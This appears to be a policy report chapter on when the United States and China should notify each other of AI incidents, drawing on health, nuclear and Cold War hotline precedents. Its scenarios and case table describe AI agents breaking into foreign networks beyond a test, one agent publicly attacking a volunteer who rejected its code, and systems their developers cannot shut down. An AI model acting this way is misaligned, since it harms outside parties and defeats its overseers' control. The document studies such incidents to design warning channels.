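Fear of losing control may keep leaders cautious. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of recent books on nuclear competition, finds support in them for the idea that the risk of inadvertent escalation helps restrain states that could destroy each other from going to war. But the risk can restrain leaders only if they see it. Posen made that point in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), writing that leaders on both sides have to recognise the pressures of a conventional war to guard against them. Few ministers have any experience of an AI accident abroad, so they may not recognise the pressures one creates.

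Detailed scenarios are also scarce. In *Caught in the Undertow*, Baker (2025) suggests that uncrewed vessels could make escalation less predictable in the "gray zone", where states harass each other without open fighting. A state might misjudge how strongly its rival would react to a small provocation. But Baker accepts that this is not inevitable, and examines what might trigger a chain of reactions rather than how it would unfold. Designers of a warning system need to know how it would unfold, including who would be deciding what, and by when.

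Horowitz makes the most careful sceptical case, writing that militaries are too early in their use of AI for anyone to make even a weak empirical claim about its effect on nuclear stability. That effect depends largely on a state's confidence in its *second-strike forces*, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. A state that trusts those forces has little reason to hand early warning or launch decisions to fast but unreliable software, but one that fears losing them in a first strike has more reason to take that risk. He suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples of the second kind.

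He also expects the danger to change over time. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and about the right amount once they have experience with it. The first stage is the most dangerous, but the second is also risky because officials may ignore an algorithm that has correctly identified a false alarm.

His argument is about nuclear forces, and confidence in missile submarines would not help the ministers in the hospital example find out who sent the agent. But it could let them wait longer before responding, because a government that is sure it can still retaliate later has time to investigate first.

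## When one state should tell another

Two governments that agree on what an AI incident is must still agree on which incidents require urgent notice. The OECD's definition is too broad for this purpose because it covers a minor financial loss as well as the shutdown of a hospital. If 1,000 incidents a year met the definition, a government that reported them all would send nearly three notices a day. If the other side might mistake only ten of those incidents for attacks, 99% of the notices would not be urgent, and the staff receiving them would soon stop reading closely. But if the government waited for confirmed deaths, it might send its notice after the other side had retaliated.

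*Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of a December 2025 discussion among 36 experts, recommends a broad definition for domestic reporting, with duties that grow with severity. States could likewise share broad definitions and use the notification threshold to limit which incidents they report to each other.

### Rules for diseases, nuclear accidents and banks

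*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of eight established systems for handling incidents. The systems for health, nuclear accidents and finance set their thresholds quite differently.

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, combine a list with a test. Countries must always report smallpox, wild poliovirus, new subtypes of human influenza and SARS. For any other event, officials ask four questions:

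- Is it serious?
- Is it unusual?
- Could it spread internationally?
- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The list prevents hesitation over the most dangerous known diseases. The test also covers diseases nobody has seen before, and officials can apply it before they know the cause.

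Under the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, a state's duty to notify others depends on whether the fallout could cross a border, not on how bad the accident is at home. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), introduced four years later, rates events from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (a major accident), but governments use it to inform the public, not to decide whether to notify other states. Keeping notification separate from severity ratings would suit AI incidents, because officials could send the notice without first agreeing on the severity.

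The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer failures at financial firms. An incident is "major" if it affects a critical service and passes thresholds such as 100,000 clients affected, lasting 24 hours, two member states affected or €100,000 in losses. Every month, firms must also check for incidents from the past six months that appear to share a root cause, and add up their effects. If the same fault cuts off 40,000 different clients on each of three occasions, the failures together pass the client threshold, though none does alone. Neither the OECD's definition of an AI incident nor California's law has a rule for adding up related incidents.

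These systems are only partial models for rival states. A government that learns of fallout from a neighbour's reactor wants to know where it will spread, and seldom has to wonder whether the release was deliberate. Health and nuclear notices also go to an international agency, whereas the United States and China would notify each other directly.

### A test with eight gates

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible criteria and kept eight, which they arranged as a flowchart. They call its strongest outcome "escalate", meaning that an incident goes up to the international level and other states join the response. Below, that outcome appears as *notify*. An *alert* passes on information or offers support. *Discard* means no international action. An official works through the gates in order:

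1. Did an AI system help cause the event? If clearly not, discard. If the evidence is weak or disputed, keep the case open and look for more.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military and national security systems.
3. Has one of three emergencies occurred? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a dangerous model's weights, without confirmed containment; and a system that its developer cannot confirm it is able to correct or shut down. Any of them means notify.
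4. Does the event share a root cause with an earlier one? The official looks back about 30 days for a technical cause (such as the same model), 60 for a similar kind of use or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. Related events go through the next gate as one.
5. Has harm occurred, and how bad is it? The scale runs from level 1 (negligible) to level 5 (catastrophic), with a separate rating for each kind of harm. Level 4 (severe) or above in any of them means notify.
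6. Is the harm crossing borders? Confirmed harm in two or more countries means notify. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if it is irreversible or if containing it requires action in another country. Other harm that is still spreading across borders means alert.
7. Is any of the harm irreversible, with consequences for other countries? If so, notify.
8. Did the event narrowly miss severe harm, because of a fault that other developers or countries might share? If so, alert. If not, discard.

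The third gate comes before any question about harm because there is little time to intervene, the likely harm is severe and permanent, and nobody can see the whole chain of events. For example, a developer can see that someone has stolen its model but not what the thieves do with it.

For the seventh gate, Gomez and colleagues use *D*, the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). Officials estimate it for four stages of recovery: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and restoring society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for the later stages too. Since the true value is rarely known at first, officials begin with the worst estimate that fits the evidence and revise it later. This guards against dismissing a permanent loss too early, but it makes notification more likely in doubtful cases.

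Intent was one of the discarded criteria. Gomez and colleagues argue that officials can rarely establish it in the first hours and do not need it, since the health regulations apply to both natural and deliberate outbreaks. Leaving out intent is sensible when deciding whether an incident needs an international response. It causes a problem between rivals, because notices of an attack under way and notices of an accident should go to different people.

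### Ten real incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the gates on ten incidents. Five ended in notification, two in an alert and three in a discard.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Notify | Severe harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including minors, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Notify | Harm in 12 or more jurisdictions |
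| Researchers found an open database with about 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot use linked to psychosis, suicidal thoughts and emotional dependence | Notify | Harm spreading across borders |
| An agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert | A hazard that other agents might share |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | No established AI role |
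| Israel's reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military system |
| OpenAI did not alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI did not help cause the event |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated material | Notify | Severe combined harm |
| A Russian network planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Notify | Severe combined harm |

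In several of these cases, one different fact could have changed the result. If an AI model had given expert help with the ricin, that case would have gone straight from discard to notify. If criminals had used the agents' tokens to move money before the researchers reported the database, that alert would have become a notification.

The test shows that people can apply the gates to real events, but not that different people would get the same answers. Gomez and colleagues chose and judged the ten incidents themselves, and they acknowledge that others might judge differently. They are also inconsistent about the Grok images, writing in one passage that the severity gate caught them and in another that they never reached level 4 and the cross-border gate caught them. The outcome is the same either way, but two hostile ministries would find it harder than one research team to agree on a severity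 level.

The first case also shows the problem with ignoring intent in a rule between rivals. Gomez and colleagues describe the hackers as linked to China. Telling other victims about the campaign would be useful, but if the United States notified Beijing of it, the notice would be an accusation and might damage a channel meant for accidents.

### Why rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues found four patterns in the design of existing rules that lead them to miss or misclassify incidents.

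Some rules apply only once harm is confirmed. California's rule on stolen model weights is one example, but the developer may never hear of a death or injury that follows the theft. Other rules have regulators rate each incident separately. A single fake image might rate level 2 or 3, so a regulator who rated the images one by one would never find a severe incident.

Legal language can also be too vague to apply under time pressure. An engineer at two in the morning cannot work out whether an agent has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and colleagues suggest that officials agree on measurable substitutes for such phrases beforehand and test them on real cases. For a break-in, one substitute might be whether the agent opened files containing personal data.

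The fourth pattern is treating a continuing condition as a single event. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs such as mania, psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Such harm crosses borders constantly, so the sixth gate would require a notification every day. Banks handle fraud by setting a normal level of losses and raising an alarm when losses exceed it, and a similar baseline would work better here. For rival states, this pattern is the least urgent of the four, since nobody is likely to mistake a slow rise in emotional dependence for an attack.

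The first two patterns matter more. A rule that applied only after harm occurred would delay the warning in the hospital case, and one applied to each incident separately would miss a series of break-ins with one cause. Grouping incidents also has a weakness, because the time limits can expire before anyone discovers an incident. Anthropic discovered its January break-in only in August, too late to group it with a new incident even under the 90-day rule.

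### An agent breaks into a foreign company

In a hypothetical case, a developer's agent breaks into a payroll company in a rival country during a test. Over six hours, it copies the records of 2,000 employees and finds a password that would let it stop wage payments to a million people. The developer then shuts it down.

According to the logs, an AI system caused the break-in, and the system is civilian, so the case passes the first two gates. The shutdown worked, so there is no emergency at the third gate, and there is no related incident at the fourth. The loss of privacy is real but limited, probably level 2 or 3. At the sixth gate, only one country has suffered harm, and the harm has stopped spreading. The copied records may be a permanent loss of privacy, but this has no consequences for other countries. At the eighth gate, the unused password counts as a near miss that other developers'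 agents could repeat, so the result is an alert.

This is a mild result for an event in which one country's software broke into another country's company. The sixth gate first counts the countries that suffered harm, and here there is only one, because the cause is in one country and all the harm is in the other. Under the nuclear convention, the equivalent accident would clearly call for notification. Rival states that adopt the framework should therefore ask whether the cause and the harm are in different countries.

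The classification also depends too much on when the developer reports. While the agent was still copying records, only the developer's country could switch it off, so the sixth gate would have led to a notification. A developer that waited to report until it had stopped the agent would receive a milder classification than one that reported immediately.

### An uncrewed naval vessel hits a warship

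In a hypothetical case, a navy's uncrewed patrol boat is steering itself at night when it hits a rival's frigate. The collision sinks the boat, damages the frigate's hull and leaves two of the frigate's sailors with minor injuries.

Wherever the rules exclude military systems, as the EU's AI Act does, the case is excluded at the second gate. Gomez and colleagues don't propose a military exclusion, but they discarded the Gaza targeting case because of one, even though they rated its severity at level 5. They suggest a "refer out" route to pass serious military cases to another body. The United States and China may be developing a channel that could receive them. When the two agreed on the AI incident channel in September, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A referral would help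 only if the officials on the military line had agreed to take such cases.

If military systems are in scope, the boat gets much further through the gates. An AI system probably helped to cause the collision, though the owner would have to rule out a remote operator. The third gate needs rewording because it depends on whether the *developer* can shut the system down, while a navy controls its own boats. The harm is perhaps level 3. At the sixth gate, both countries have lost something. If officials treat each vessel as part of the country whose flag it flies, harm has occurred in two jurisdictions and the result is "notify". If they count only the frigate, the case reaches the eighth gate and probably ends in an alert, because the collision could easily have killed people and other boats may run the same software.

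The table shows how changing one fact at a time would affect the results. For the collision, military systems are assumed to be in scope unless otherwise stated.

| Event | Changed fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | The developer cannot confirm that it is able to shut the agent down | Notify (gate 3) |
| Break-in | The same model broke into several other companies that month | Notify if the combined harm reaches level 4 (gate 5) |
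| Break-in | The agent stops the wages of a million people | Probably notify (gate 5) |
| Break-in | Some of the employees live in a third country | Notify (gate 6) |
| Break-in | The password does not work | Discard (gate 8) |
| Break-in | An intelligence service ordered it | No change |
| Collision | The rules exclude military systems | Discard (gate 2) |
| Collision | A person was steering by remote control, and no AI system played a part | Discard (gate 1) |
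| Collision | Several sailors die | Notify (gate 5) |
| Collision | The boat turns away at the last moment | Alert if a collision would have caused severe harm and other vessels share the fault; otherwise discard (gate 8) |

None of the eight gates covers the risk that makes both events dangerous, which is that the other side might take the event for an attack. One reported version of the American and Chinese plan does. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which cites Reuters, the two sides might tell each other about a rogue AI system detected anywhere in the world, and about an act by an autonomous system that the other could misinterpret as an attack. Officials would have to guess how a foreign government thinks, but they can start by asking what they would suspect if the same thing happened to them. By that test, the payroll break-in,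 the collision and even the near miss at sea would call for a notice.

### Candidate triggers for the United States and China

The governments' public statements give little guidance on when one state should tell another about an AI incident. Their September statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refer only to a channel for "incidents". A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent had spoken of incidents that could threaten national security, The Straits Times reported. On 10 November he spoke of "serious incidents", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government would decide for itself what is serious or a threat to national security. After the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked Trump what minimal AI safeguards would mean, and he said that he and Xi had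 not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

Three analysts gave VOA more concrete ideas. They were describing likely priorities rather than drafting rules, but their suggestions would work quite differently if used as thresholds.

Paul Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This trigger has the great advantage that the developer can see such access in its own logs. In the reconstructed hospital case, the tester who read the log at 08:50 could tell at once that the agent had entered a foreign network, but not that ambulances were going to other towns. Kyle Chan's trigger is serious physical or economic harm, so under it the tester would have had to find out about the ambulances before he knew there was anything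 to report.

Triolo's trigger is too broad because it would cover an agent that used a leaked password to read a hobby forum. It would also cover espionage, which neither government would report, so it should apply only to access that no government ordered. It would miss the naval collision, which Chan's trigger might cover. Chan's trigger would also keep the line free for important matters, but it repeats the first of the four design patterns, in which the sender waits for harm that it often cannot see.

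Melanie Sisson suggests that word of an incident should quickly reach both leaders if it affects nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. These categories would work well as a list of incidents that states must always report, as they must with smallpox. They could not be the only grounds for notification, because none of the published accounts of the 2026 break-ins mentions nuclear command.

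The three suggestions would work better together, in the manner of the health regulations. Incidents that touch nuclear command would always require a notice, as would an agent inside the other country's systems that its developer cannot stop. For everything else that no government ordered, officials could ask three questions:

- Did an AI system act without permission against someone in the other country?
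- Did it cause serious harm there, or nearly do so?
- Could the other government take it for an attack?

One state would notify the other if the answer to at least two of the questions was yes. For the payroll break-in, the answer is yes to the first and third questions, and for the collision, to the second and third. For the hobby forum, it is yes only to the first, so no notice would be required. The deadline would have to be a few hours, because the WHO's 24 hours would be too long for ministers dealing with a closed hospital.

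Nobody has tested such a rule on realistic cases. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start a war or make one worse. If officials from both countries separately worked through twenty invented incidents and then compared answers, they would soon see which questions they interpret differently.

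Someone also has to apply the threshold at short notice. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main American agency for testing AI, a centre in the Commerce Department, has an annual budget of only $15 million, against nearly $90 million for Britain's AISI. China has no equivalent centre. Its internet regulator, industry ministry, planning commission and science ministry share oversight of AI companies, so they could spend the first few hours passing a developer's report between them.

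## Agreements and channels for warning another state

A government that wants to warn another about a stray AI agent needs a communication line and someone at the other end who will read the warning. The United States and the Soviet Union signed three agreements between 1963 and 1972 that set up such arrangements for nuclear weapons and warships, and most proposals for AI borrow from them. The United States and China also have communication lines, but with a worse record. In September 2026 they promised to add one for AI.

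### Three Cold War agreements

The hotline agreement of June 1963, a short and mostly technical document, provided for a telegraph circuit from Washington to Moscow by way of London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The line carried text rather than voice, which gave both sides a written record and time to translate messages and consider their replies. Operators sent test messages around the clock to find faults before the line was needed in a crisis.

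The best example of the hotline's use comes from the Six-Day War. On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft to investigate, which Soviet forces nearby could have mistaken for the start of an American intervention. He told Premier Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Johnson's message was easy to believe because the Soviets could watch the aircraft themselves.

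The hotline was less useful when one side had acted deliberately. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter protested over the hotline, then said publicly that Leonid Brezhnev's reply had misstated the facts. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, concedes that it is hard to measure how much hotlines help, because most crisis messages are secret and nobody can observe how the same crises would have gone without a hotline.

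The hotline agreement left open what the two governments should tell each other. The Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971 filled that gap for nuclear weapons. Each side must notify the other of:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war;
- unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk;
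- planned missile launches that will leave its territory in the other side's direction, in advance.

The owner of a stray weapon must also try to disarm or destroy it before it does damage. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side must act in a way that the other is less likely to misread, and may ask the other for information. The two sides send urgent messages over the hotline.

Two features of this agreement would suit AI. The duty to notify depends on what an event might lead to, so states don't have to wait for damage or deaths before giving notice. It also covers *unexplained* incidents, so a state has to report events it doesn't yet understand. An AI version could require a government to give notice when an agent from its country is inside a foreign network for unknown reasons, and to have the agent switched off.

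The weakness is that the state with the embarrassing failure decides whether it was dangerous enough to report. In November 1979, a training tape made American computers show a Soviet attack. The story leaked to the press, and Brezhnev complained to Carter. An American official could argue that the alarm had created no risk of war because staff had caught it in time. A company or ministry could make the same argument about almost any AI agent it had stopped.

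Ruhl proposes an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modeled on the 1971 agreement. Just as the 1971 agreement requires notice of missile launches, the new one could require notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. But a training run is not visible or frightening like a missile crossing the ocean, and companies treat their training plans as trade secrets. Advance notice of a hacking test in which agents have internet access would be closer to the launch clause. Even with that notice, a rival might mistake a real attack during the announced period for part of the test.

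The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is more about conduct than warning. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided, as the American destroyer *Walker* did with two Soviet ships on consecutive days in May 1967. Under the agreement, ships must stay well clear of one another and use agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Each navy gives three to five days' notice of actions that endanger shipping or aircraft. The two navies report collisions to each other through their attachés, and delegations meet every year to review how the rules are working.

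The yearly review under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement let American and Soviet naval officers go through each other's complaints in private, so a captain's bad behaviour could be reported to his superiors without becoming a diplomatic protest. Dangerous encounters became less common after 1972, though improving relations between the two countries may account for part of the decline. The agreement did not stop deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

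### The lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a line between their militaries, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. In 1998 they also signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), under which officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The MMCA contains no rules of conduct, but the two defence ministries agreed on non-binding rules for encounters between ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015.

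The first test of the leaders' hotline was the kind of accident an AI incident channel would have to explain. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said its planners had used outdated maps and meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. Calls on the hotline went unanswered, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, and President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for a week. Many people in China still think the bombing was deliberate.

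On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Again, nobody in Beijing answered the hotline. The MMCA, by then three years old, provided for regular meetings about safety but did not oblige either side to answer calls.

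*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that a call on the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice. In the hospital case, the tester read the agent's log at 08:50. A call requested then would have gone through two days later, long after the ministers had chosen their response. China also left the link unused during US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, when it cancelled several related military dialogues, and when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

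But American officials have used the link to reassure China at least once. Ruhl recounts that in 2020, American defence officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack around the time of the US election. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack.

### Rules for uncrewed craft

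The captain's role is the hardest part of the 1972 agreement to copy for AI, because the rules rely on a trained person who can judge whether a ship is "well clear" of another and read a signal lamp. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) both suggested an *International Autonomous Incidents Agreement*, a version of the 1972 rules for uncrewed and autonomous military systems. Ruhl cites Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, who has also pointed to the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the US-China rivalry.

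The table adapts the main rules of 1972 to an uncrewed patrol boat. The right-hand column is a suggestion and does not come from either proposal.

| Rule of 1972 | Difficulty without a crew | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Stay well clear | Software needs a figure, and the agreement gives none | A minimum distance, greater for groups of craft |
| Announce manoeuvres by agreed signals | Nobody aboard can answer a lamp or a radio call | A light or beacon that marks the boat as uncrewed, and a contact ashore |
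| Do not aim weapons at passing ships | A sensor that follows a ship may look as if it is aiming | A ban on tracking ships with targeting radar |
| Give notice of dangerous actions | None | The same rule, extended to trials of uncrewed craft |
| Report collisions | The owner may have lost contact and not know of one | A duty to report lost contact as well |
| Review the rules every year | New software can change a boat's behaviour within weeks | An extra review after a major update |

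The rule about lost contact would matter most in a crisis. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, an American system loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea. The US military would want China to know that the craft's actions were unintended. The owner can send such a notice before anything has gone wrong, when it is most believable.

In March 2023, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the sea. The collision happened even though the 1972 agreement already required pilots to approach the other side's aircraft with great caution. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, and the Pentagon then released video from the drone's camera. The dispute was easier to contain because the drone had no crew and nobody died. But the Russian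 pilots may also have taken risks that they would not have taken near a crewed plane. A person was flying the drone remotely, so the case is weak evidence of how autonomous aircraft would behave.

Thomas Shugart, a former American submarine officer, has proposed rules for uncrewed craft. In an exercise by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, players favoured adopting rules of this kind even if China did not. A state benefits from holding its own craft to published rules. For example, if American boats are known to keep 500 metres from Chinese warships, a boat that comes within 50 metres is more likely to look broken than aggressive. However, a Chinese captain could use the same rule to push American boats out of the way by steering towards them, so the rules would need an exception for cases where the other ship closes the distance. The players' preferences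 are not evidence that either navy would accept this drawback.

### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

The United States and China announced their AI agreement after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, in separate texts that ChinaTechNews quotes. According to the White House, the two countries "established" a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to set up a channel between them for communicating about incidents. The Chinese State Council's version is nearly identical, except that the two sides agreed on the establishment of the dialogue and would hold the next exchange in November.

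The two texts differ more in what they call the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "artificial intelligence". The White House said that the two presidents had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing kept using the old one. Both sides clearly mean the same thing, so the difference does little harm, but it is an awkward start for a channel that will depend on officials who speak different languages using the same name for the same event.

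A potentially more important difference appears in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. It describes the channel as one for "major sudden incidents" (*zhongda tufa shijian*), while the official texts refer only to incidents. *Tufa shijian* is the Chinese legal term for an emergency, and *zhongda* is the usual name for the second-highest grade of accident disaster. The wording may be the newspaper's own, but if Chinese negotiators have that category in mind, Beijing's threshold for a warning could be far higher than Washington's.

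The 1971 agreement named the events that required a notice and the line to send it on. The September texts do neither.

The agreement does have an institutional home of a sort. The two sides held their first AI dialogue in September during a round of trade talks, as part of the consultation mechanism they use for tariffs, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News names the chairs as Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. (It was the first dialogue under this mechanism only. Officials from the Biden administration had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks.)

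At the September summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their armed forces, ABC News reported from China's one-page summary. In November the militaries were still working on it. Progress had been slow because of differing views within the US administration, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

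Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and an MMCA working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. The working group could add rules for uncrewed craft to its agenda without a new agreement between the presidents.

### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the AI dialogue to cover more than alerts. The Straits Times reported that the two sides would also exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

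Bessent described the presidents' agreement on military AI to CNBC the next day but left its scope unclear. The Straits Times quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later to a ban on launching a "major military operation" without a human. A ship's defensive gun that fires by itself at an approaching drone would break the first version but probably not the second. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the understanding, so nobody can check which version the presidents meant. By contrast, the White House put in writing in November 2024 that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on keeping human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

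The status of the dialogue itself is less clear. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade mechanism. On 24 November, the Chinese news site Caixin published an essay by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, with a caption that still placed the next round in November. The essay proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had taken place, or to have published a notification threshold or a staffing plan. They may have settled both in private. A secret threshold could work between two governments, but the companies that have to supply the information would also need to know it.

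### Two designs for the missing details

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published two designs that could add detail to the September agreement. Karson Elmgren co-wrote both, so they are better understood as two parts of one plan. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written with Clarissa Koh, describes a line for urgent notices. Godek and Elmgren describe a standing dialogue that would prepare for such notices and follow up on them.

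| | Notification channel | Standing dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fast technical messages about incidents | Shared definitions, routine exchange, notification procedures, review after incidents |
| Form | Voluntary line with three tiers, which set when and how the two sides use it | Coordinating group with subgroups, introduced in phases |
| Participants | Civilian agencies | Technical officials, industry and cybersecurity representatives, in civilian and military subgroups |
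| Main models | Nuclear, cyber and public health notification | The MMCA |
| Military incidents | Not the intended host | Military subgroups, with adapted defence channels for incidents in the physical world |

The State Department could host the American end of the channel, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's agency for testing AI. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notices with Russia. China's foreign ministry would be the natural counterpart, with technical help from the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the Cyberspace Administration lead, so that a notice reaches people who understand it without first going up through the political hierarchy.

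Their channel would carry facts about shared risks such as malfunctions, stolen models and misuse by criminals. It would exclude attribution, intelligence and arguments about AI policy, and the two governments would use other channels for plainly hostile acts by states. Excluding accusations is sensible, because officials who expect one in every message will stop opening them. But the most useful thing a government can include in a warning is that the agent belongs to a company in its own country and no official sent it, which is a kind of attribution. The rules should let a government attribute an incident to its own side, even if it may not attribute one to the other.

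The notification design's definition of an incident is also narrow, because it covers only dangers to people or property that call for a fast response on a large scale. This excludes slow problems such as a model's gradual decline in quality, which do not belong on an emergency line. It probably also excludes an agent that copies 2,000 payroll records in a rival country, and perhaps even the closed hospital, if one hospital does not count as large-scale. Both could look like attacks, and a lower threshold for events that the other state might misread would cover them without opening the line to everything else.

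The standing dialogue is slower to set up, but the channel depends on it. Two governments cannot use a notice template until they agree on what its terms mean, and the notification design calls for a shared taxonomy. The dialogue would also give the same officials a reason to meet when nothing is wrong. Elmgren and Koh similarly want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the line "operationally warm."

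### Who should run the channel, and for whom

Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first, as they did after Pelosi's visit. Civilian agencies also deal with the companies that own frontier models. The case for a military host is strongest at sea and in the air, where officers deciding whether to fire can't wait for a message from a foreign ministry. Godek and Elmgren's plan to divide the work is therefore better than a single host. Their dialogue would have both civilian and military subgroups, and adapted defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as drones and ships. The civilian and military lines should share a duty desk, or at least have each other's telephone numbers, because it often won't be clear from a first report which kind of system is involved. The American nuclear centre already combines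 civilian and military leadership, with a director from the State Department and a senior military officer as deputy.

For now, the officials who negotiate tariffs handle the AI dialogue, rather than foreign ministries or armed forces. This has some merits, because the trade talks have survived eight rounds and the people who lead them can reach their presidents quickly. But either side could start to bargain over the incident channel too. Elmgren and Koh point out that China has sought concessions before in return for joining bilateral mechanisms, and they think the best protection is for both governments to believe they need the channel about equally. At the September summit, the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months. A warning line should not have to be renegotiated as often as a tariff, so its technical staff would be better placed in agencies that keep working when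 the trade talks stop.

The argument for limiting an agreement to the United States and China is that two parties can agree faster than twenty, and these two lead in frontier AI. In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough for governing AI worldwide. He said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel but remained willing to talk to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

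A strictly bilateral line would not have helped Australia in 2026. It would also be poorly suited to one of Ruhl's scenarios, in which China learns that a leading AI system in a third country is amassing money on stock markets and trying to enter systems connected to critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington could discuss it on their line, but the only people able to shut the system down would be elsewhere. The two powers could start alone and let other states join later, as the IAPS design allows, provided they use a notice format that others can adopt. The OECD's common form would be a reasonable basis for one.

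Whether two governments use an existing hotline or build a new one matters less than how the line is staffed and how quickly it can be used. Ruhl would accept the existing hotlines, and an agreement to use them could be in place within weeks. Elmgren and Koh want a dedicated channel because the existing ones lack specialists, set procedures and speed. They are right about those gaps, but a new line alone would not fill them. That would take an AI specialist on duty at each end and a rule that removes the 48-hour wait, and an old line with both would provide most of what a new one offers. The better reason for a new line is political. Beijing has declined calls on both the leaders' hotline and the Defense Telephone Link, and officials at a technical agency may find it easier to reply on a line without that history.

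### If nobody picks up

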